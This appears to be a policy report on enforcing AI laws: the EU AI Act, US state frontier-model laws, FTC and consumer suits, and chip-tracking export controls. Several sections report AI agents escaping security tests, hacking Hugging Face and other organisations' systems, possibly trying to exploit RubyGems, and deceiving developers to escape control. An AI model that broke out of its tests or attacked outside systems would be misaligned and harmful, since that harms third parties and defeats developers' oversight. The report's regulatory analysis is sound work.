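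In May, OpenAI agents also used RubyGems, a public software repository. Outside researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw in it. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the attempt.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. The tests should have been simulations, but a set-up mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given Claude real internet access. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

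The Office got its powers on 2 August and used them before the end of the month. It sent one set of demands to some unnamed developers of the most advanced models. The demands covered how the companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said that the Office did not write to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

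The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks. By then, the duty to publish had applied to new models for a year. Some of these companies may have had only older models, but there were enough companies to suggest that many had ignored a duty that carried no penalty.

The Commission confirmed the demands on 1 September. Six days later it said it had received a report from OpenAI about the German website, but it refused to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. The code allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or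 the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems by 18 September, four months after the event (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI may have thought it did not have to report it, because the Act does not make clear how bad an incident must be to count as serious. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report some future incidents.

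In October the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. On 6 November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen said the companies had sent reports but the Commission still lacked the full picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

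Replies to the Commission's request for information arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission said only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers.

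About three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first formal questions about the incidents. The Office knew about the Hugging Face attack from the start, and from 2 August it had the power to request more information, so poor detection and a lack of power don't explain most of the wait. Its small staff had more than 30 other companies to deal with, and the Office prefers to talk to companies informally first. It is hard to tell from outside which of these mattered more.

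### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The main legal question in these cases is whether the AI Office can use its powers on unreleased models, and more staff would not settle it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. The AI Act exempts some research and testing, and many of its duties begin when a company puts a product on the European market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, as saying that using the Office's powers on such models "raises complex interpretive questions".

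The Commission has given more than one answer about when the rules apply to a model. In September it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce severe risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October a Commission official said the rules would not be applied during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market.

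These two readings would lead to very different enforcement. Suppose a developer tests a dangerous model on a computer that it has carelessly left connected to the internet. On the first reading, the developer has already broken the rules, and the Office can make it cut the connection. On the second, the Office has to wait until the model attacks somebody and the attack affects the EU.

Four members of the European Parliament reject both readings. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their argument that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so a company could quote him in its defence, but a court would give more weight to the text than to his opinion.

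The AI Act's text gives the Commission some support, because Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest if the company later sells the model or was testing one already on sale, and weakest for a research model that the company never releases.

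OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for things that happened before 2 August, because it had no power to fine anyone until then. A failure to report is easier to punish, because it can continue after that date. If OpenAI had a duty to report the RubyGems incident, it was still breaching that duty in September.

Even if the Commission wins these arguments, its strongest power is little use here, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a company could say it had shut the model down and was using another. He suggested that regulators could instead require precautions, such as keeping models off the internet until the company has fixed the safety problem. Such a precaution would also apply to the model the company switched to.

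### Talk first or punish early?

The AI Office calls its informal talks with companies a "first tool of choice". It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission page of official answers, that these talks will continue and may intensify, and that it may use its formal powers where the talks are not enough.

Campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, an approach that Kleiman's model of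 concentrated enforcement supports.

However, the Office has good reasons to talk with developers. Nobody yet knows what a proper risk assessment is for a model that can hack its way out of a test, and developers know more about their models than the Office does. Talks also cost less than formal cases. If the Office rushed into a case over an unreleased model and lost, other developers would learn that it had no power over their testing.

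The first year's evidence suggests that talks work better when backed by the threat of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early, but only days before its powers began and shortly before they told everyone else. In March, the larger providers had been slow to share information, and more than 30 companies had stayed out of the talks. This is consistent with what Shimshack found about advice to polluters.

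The Office can combine the two by asking formal questions early and leaving fines for later. In May, Christoph had recommended that it start by demanding information from every company that had signed the code of practice, to find gaps before they became normal. The August demands partly followed this advice but left out companies already in close contact with the Office. This saves staff time, but a developer that cooperates with the Office may still be careless in its work. OpenAI had signed the code and was talking to the Office, yet its agents took over a German website for seven weeks without the Office noticing.

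The Commission has also said that it will place more trust in companies that sign the code and send more demands for information to those that don't. Meta has not signed. If the Office follows through, signing will save companies work, which encourages them to sign with little effort from the Office. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned that demands for information are a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". The commitments procedure may be the best next step for a small office, because it can produce binding safeguards without a long dispute over a fine.

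### How long a case might take

The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which makes the biggest technology companies treat smaller rivals fairly. Cases under these laws are the best guide to how quickly it might enforce the AI Act, because the Commission itself investigates and fines companies under all three. Data protection cases took longer, partly because they had to pass between national regulators.

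| Case | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, X | Proceedings in December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025 | 24 months |
| Digital Markets Act, Apple and Meta | Proceedings in March 2024 | Fines of €500 million and €200 million in April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Markets Act, Google | Duty to comply from March 2024 | €890 million fine in July 2026 | 28 months |

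The Commission opened its case against X within four months of the law applying to the largest platforms. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. Christoph thinks the early cases still had an effect, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. The team had years of experience with competition law and more staff than the AI Office.

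If the Commission opens its AI cases in December 2026 or January 2027 and they take 13 to 24 months, any fine will come between January 2028 and January 2029. That would be 18 to 30 months after the Hugging Face attack, not counting any appeal. By then, the companies will have replaced the models involved several times.

The Commission can move faster when the law sets a deadline. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI companies access to its Android software, and it had six months to finish them (AP, *EU steps in to make sure Google gives rivals access*, 2026). The aim was to tell Google what to do, without investigating or deciding whether it had broken the law.

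The AI Office could take a similar approach. It can require better safeguards for tests without waiting for a fine. For dangerous models, an order or a binding commitment in spring 2027 would do more good than a large fine in 2028.

### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. After the Google fine in July, he said the EU was "robbing" them and would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

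The Commission has fined American companies despite the threats, and nobody has shown that the threats delayed the AI cases. They may still affect its next decisions. A commitment from OpenAI would annoy Washington less than a fine of 3 per cent of the company's turnover, so the Commission might settle for weak promises. It also wants the companies' goodwill because its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed in September to bring the leading developers together to discuss slowing the technology down.

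The US government can also limit what the AI Office can check. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office's right to demand access is of little use if the company's own government forbids the company to grant it. The Office could keep the model off the European market, but that would not stop the model from attacking European computers from elsewhere.

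Virkkunen has pointed out that several American states are investigating too. That makes it harder for the White House to present the European cases as an attack on American industry.

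## Can US states and the Federal Trade Commission make AI developers comply?

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, long before the EU or any American state could fine the developers of the most powerful AI models. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It is the clearest example so far of an AI law that companies could ignore at little risk.

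### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use automated hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that broke the law daily for a year could owe more than $500,000.

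The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This can work when a shop refuses a refund, because the customer knows about the problem, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. An employer that hides its software also keeps applicants from learning they have grounds to complain.

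Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains that the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the recruiter. An employer that scores every applicant can therefore publish nothing if it decides that its recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience, and nobody outside the company can see whether that is true.

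Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find audits from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and had collected 116 audits by early November 2024.

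Fewer than 5 per cent of the 391 employers had posted an audit, but the others were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Their websites would look the same as those of employers that ignored the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them, since doing so could lead to a lawsuit.

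In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June of that year. DCWP's compliance checks had found one violation. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that DCWP had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software were misrouted.

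New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) accepted most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better training should help, because DCWP staff overlooked problems that other officials could see. It will help less with employers that disclose nothing, which the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), identified as a particular difficulty. Addressing that problem would take a change in the law, such as requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply, so that failing to disclose would be a violation.

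### Three laws on the most powerful models

California, New York and Illinois avoid part of this problem by using compute and revenue to determine which developers their laws on advanced AI cover. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

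The table draws on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and a summary of the Illinois law by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
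| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Developers pay for administration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue for the main fines. In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly. In New York, they go to the new office, which only has to consider passing them on to the attorney general, so a report could stay with officials who cannot sue over it.

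New York has given the most detail about its staffing. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although financial regulators were already working on the law. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced models and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On 17 November, the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, which was still looking for lawyers ten days later, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

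Charging developers for DIGIT's costs should protect DIGIT from the budget disputes that have held up hiring at BIS. But the law doesn't specify that the charge covers the attorney general's lawsuits, and a contested case against a rich developer could easily be the largest expense.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The state is competing with AI companies for experts. Of the people who worked on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

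Illinois has partly made up for its lack of staff by requiring developers to hire auditors. Within 30 days of receiving an audit, a developer must publish a summary and a version with sensitive details removed. The audits will check whether the developer follows its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. New York City's Local Law 144 left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). If Illinois leaves the same questions open, developers may choose the auditors who ask for least. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

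### What a $1 million fine can deter

New York's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that. Most of the developers that worry regulators are much larger. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose it skips a promised safety test to release a model a week early, and the model raises its sales by 1 per cent. The extra week brings in about $7.7 million, so the company gains even if it is certain to pay New York's higher fine of $3 million.

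Ten violations in New York could cost a developer $28 million in fines, which would hurt one with revenue of $500 million but would be less than a day's revenue for the one with $40 billion. The total will depend heavily on whether courts treat a breach that lasts for months as one violation or many. The RAISE Act sets a daily penalty only for developers that fail to register properly, and it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

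In New York, a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents, but the Act's main fines apply only to large developers. If this developer failed to report an incident, the state could not fine it under that part of the Act, even if DIGIT knew about the missing report and had enough lawyers to pursue it.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. If that is the aim, the small fines are defensible, because they only have to make honest reporting a better option for developers than silence. A $1 million fine may be enough for a developer with little to hide, but one with a serious incident to hide has far more to lose from disclosure than from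 the fine.

### The first test of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that, because of this rating, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

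Bonta's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No public action under SB 53 appears to have followed. The Midas Project found the alleged violation from documents OpenAI had published, so detection was not the obstacle. A court would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by a sentence the company had written.

When a law holds a company to its own promises, a developer that fears a lawsuit can promise less next time. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston described California's AI law as requiring little more than that a developer adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached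 certain danger points. New York will require a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of an important change to its framework, which makes weakening a promise more embarrassing but still legal.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53. The law requires a report when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to escape control, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has since called the gap a mistake.

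New York's definition is nearly the same, so its 72-hour deadline probably would not have led to a report either. But the RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements. DIGIT could try to use that power to require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computers during a test, without waiting for the legislature.

### What consumer law adds

By early September, California attorney general Rob Bonta was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he was examining whether AI companies comply with older state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. He also had an agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, when his office allowed it to restructure as a for-profit company. The agreement commits OpenAI to security measures,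 including an internal committee that reviews each model.

These older laws can work quickly when the harm is visible. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into sexual images of real people that users were making with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The same week, he ordered the company to stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Anyone could see the images online, so his staff did not have to inspect a model or wait for an incident report.

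The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It also planned to question senior executives under oath.

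The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order that binds the company for years, and breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC privacy order. For an AI developer, the order might matter more than any fine, because it could require specific safeguards and regular outside checks.

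It is uncertain whether the FTC will go that far. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents hack someone during a test they ordered. But Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that he also belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulating it. As with BIS and Megaspeed, the FTC may have the evidence and still decide not to act.

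On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. They also say OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, and some complaints cite the agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. The states want fines and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If a court agreed, consumer law would stop risky work before anyone is hurt, which SB 53 cannot do.

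Each state sued OpenAI in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026), so the company could win in Idaho and still lose in Iowa. The states can also hire outside law firms, and at least six of them had previously done so to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. But a firm paid a share of the winnings will prefer cases with large damages and is unlikely to pursue a developer for filing an incident report late.

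Settlements can be far larger than statutory fines. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. That is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A developer that saw a 1 per cent chance of a similar settlement would put the expected cost at $180 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing.

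Lawsuits are slow, however, and a smaller company may fail before one ends. A family sued over the chatbot platform Character.AI in 2024 after a child's death. By October 2026 its owner was bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general were left to raise concerns in the bankruptcy court about what would happen to users' private conversations, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). States can also need a court order just to get documents. Arizona asked for one after the games company Roblox gave incomplete answers in a child safety investigation.

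Consumer law is also poorly suited to some dangers. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so no consumer had bought it, and Hugging Face was not a customer misled by an advertisement. The states can avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI made false claims about its testing. The new state laws may help them by forcing developers to publish more claims that lawyers can check against the facts. SB 53 could then matter more as a source of evidence than for its fines.

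### Publicity and investors

Bad publicity can cost a developer more than either kind of law. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1 per cent of its value after the public learned that it had skipped a safety test, its shareholders would lose $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine in California. But the share price may recover within days, and investors may reward a company for releasing its models faster.

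Publicity also depends on outsiders finding out. Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and only days later did OpenAI identify its own models as the source. If the models had done something dangerous only inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to report it. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence about similar failures did not mean they had none.

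The states keep incident reports out of public records. This encourages developers to be frank, but it also spares them bad publicity, which is probably the penalty large companies fear most. The states will publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A better compromise might be to publish each report after a fixed delay, once the developer has repaired the fault.

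US securities law adds another check on developers with publicly traded shares by forbidding them to mislead investors about important risks. Shareholders can sue if they do. This protects the public only where harm to outsiders is likely to cost the company money. The need to inform investors therefore mainly strengthens large penalties, since investors need to know about a possible $18 billion settlement but a $1 million fine is too small to interest them.

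All these pressures work best on established companies that sell to the public. They also depend on political attention. Many attorneys general are elected, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* points out, which gives them a reason to pursue chatbots that harm children. They have much less to gain from disputing whether a company followed its own testing plan, even if the plan was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

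### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order does not cancel any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. By August 2026, KPMG still could not tell whether the administration would challenge the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

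A legal challenge can stop enforcement long before a court decides the case. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in hiring, lending and housing, and xAI sued to block it. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for a longer block on enforcement. Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one in May, but enforcement was still on hold in June, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). More staff would not have helped while the state was barred from enforcing the law. Developers elsewhere may also delay spending on compliance if they think a court or Congress will soon remove the requirement.

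General consumer law is harder to attack in this way because it applies to every industry, so states have a reason to keep using it against AI companies even after they pass AI-specific laws.

Wiener has said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), because the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, informants and the attorney general's suspicions. Copying it into federal law would spread that weakness to the whole country.

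The new majorities in the incoming Congress have promised federal legislation on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws and left enforcement to the FTC alone, developers would have one set of rules to follow, but a single reluctant chairman could leave them unenforced. Congress could avoid this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules too. The RAISE Act already contains a version of this idea. DIGIT may let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of New York's, but a developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates New York law.

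## Can technical checks, reporting duties and informants make up for missing inspectors?

An agency with few inspectors can still find out whether companies are breaking a rule, as long as it picks some of its visits at random. If a share *d* of all sites is in violation, the chance that *n* random checks all land on compliant sites is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one violator is 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

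| Share of sites in violation | Random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers barely change with the total number of sites. At the current average of about 135 end-use checks per officer a year, one officer could do 59 in a little over five months, though counting the chips in a large data centre takes longer than a typical check.

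Showing that diversion happens is much easier than finding all of it. If 50 out of 1,000 data centres are diverting chips, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but will find only about three on average. Each violator has only a 6 per cent chance of a visit, so a fine would have to be about 17 times the gain from diversion to deter it. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a violation when they visit. If half the violators can make their sites look normal, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78 per cent.

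BIS chooses its checks based on suspicion. This probably catches more violators per visit, as it did for the Indian pollution inspectors, but the results can't show how common diversion is. A few dozen random visits a year would give a rough estimate of that, and would help replace the guess about detection that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate depends on.

Visiting data centres at random works badly when a few sites do most of the smuggling. If only two of the 1,000 data centres divert chips, 59 checks have an 11 per cent chance of finding either. But if those two bought a fifth of all the chips, an agency that picked chips at random and went wherever each one was supposed to be would need only 14 visits for a 95 per cent chance. Picking chips this way requires a list of exported chips and their owners. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends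 that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, which would produce such a list.

### Checking where a chip is

Software can do part of an inspector's job by testing whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply.

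The timing works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless somebody has stolen its identity. A slow reply or none could mean that the chip has been diverted, the connection is bad or the machine is switched off.

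Silent chips could easily overwhelm a small agency. Suppose companies have exported a million chips, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and none of the diverted chips reply. If 2 per cent of the rest are also silent on a given day, there will be about 29,800 silent chips, only a third of them diverted. BIS could not investigate each one, but it could have a computer group them by site and send officers first to places where most of the chips have been silent for weeks.

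Location checks also shorten the investigation that follows. As CNAS points out, they show which devices are missing, and therefore which exporter and buyers are responsible. An agent who starts with that information has fewer payments and shipping papers to trace.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, although the company introduced it mainly to help customers manage their data centres. According to Nvidia, customers install the software themselves, and it reads information from the machines without changing how they run. It can check every day that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on older chips such as the H100 and H200. Developers have, however, demonstrated location checks on the H100.

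Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that until late 2026 most customers could choose whether to use the tool, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from all those that did. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, they would make up only a little over 1 per cent of the AI compute that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

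Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse its requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could stop selling to them, but doing so did not end Megaspeed's supply. A private requirement is weakest against the customers most likely to be smuggling, because they can buy from someone else.

### The Chip Security Act

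Congress may soon require some form of tracking for AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include it in the final version, and the last senator who needed to approve this did so on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

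The negotiators reportedly changed the Act very little, so Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is probably a good guide to it. That version gives the Commerce Department 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the president signs the bill at the end of 2026, the rule will be due at the end of 2027.

Under that version, exporters could meet the requirement with timed location checks, regular counts at the customer's site, or statements from a trusted company that controls the chips. Counting needs no new technology, and companies would have to supply the people. But a count's reliability depends on who does it, and its result is easier to dispute than that of a timed check. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, while Megaspeed reportedly imported some 50,000 more than Nvidia could find.

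Huizenga's text also lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. With that record, officers could choose visits by chip as well as by site. The department may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, after giving them time to fix the fault. This delay makes companies deal with bad connections and leaves BIS with the cases they can't explain.

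The Act would not ensure that anyone follows up on those cases. It includes no money for investigators, and the Commerce Secretary can waive the requirements if they put too much strain on American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met. The requirements apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so many chips already abroad may not be subject to the new checks.

Chip companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia's decision to require it from many foreign customers has made that objection much weaker. Cost remains a reasonable concern, and so does security, because software that reports on thousands of data centres is an attractive target for hackers. The June text requires the department to study both.

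### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also restrict its own use. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny circuits on the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working even if no official had noticed it was missing, which no other tool discussed here could do.

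Nobody has built a working prototype of these chip controls. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Chips sold before the controls were ready would not have them.

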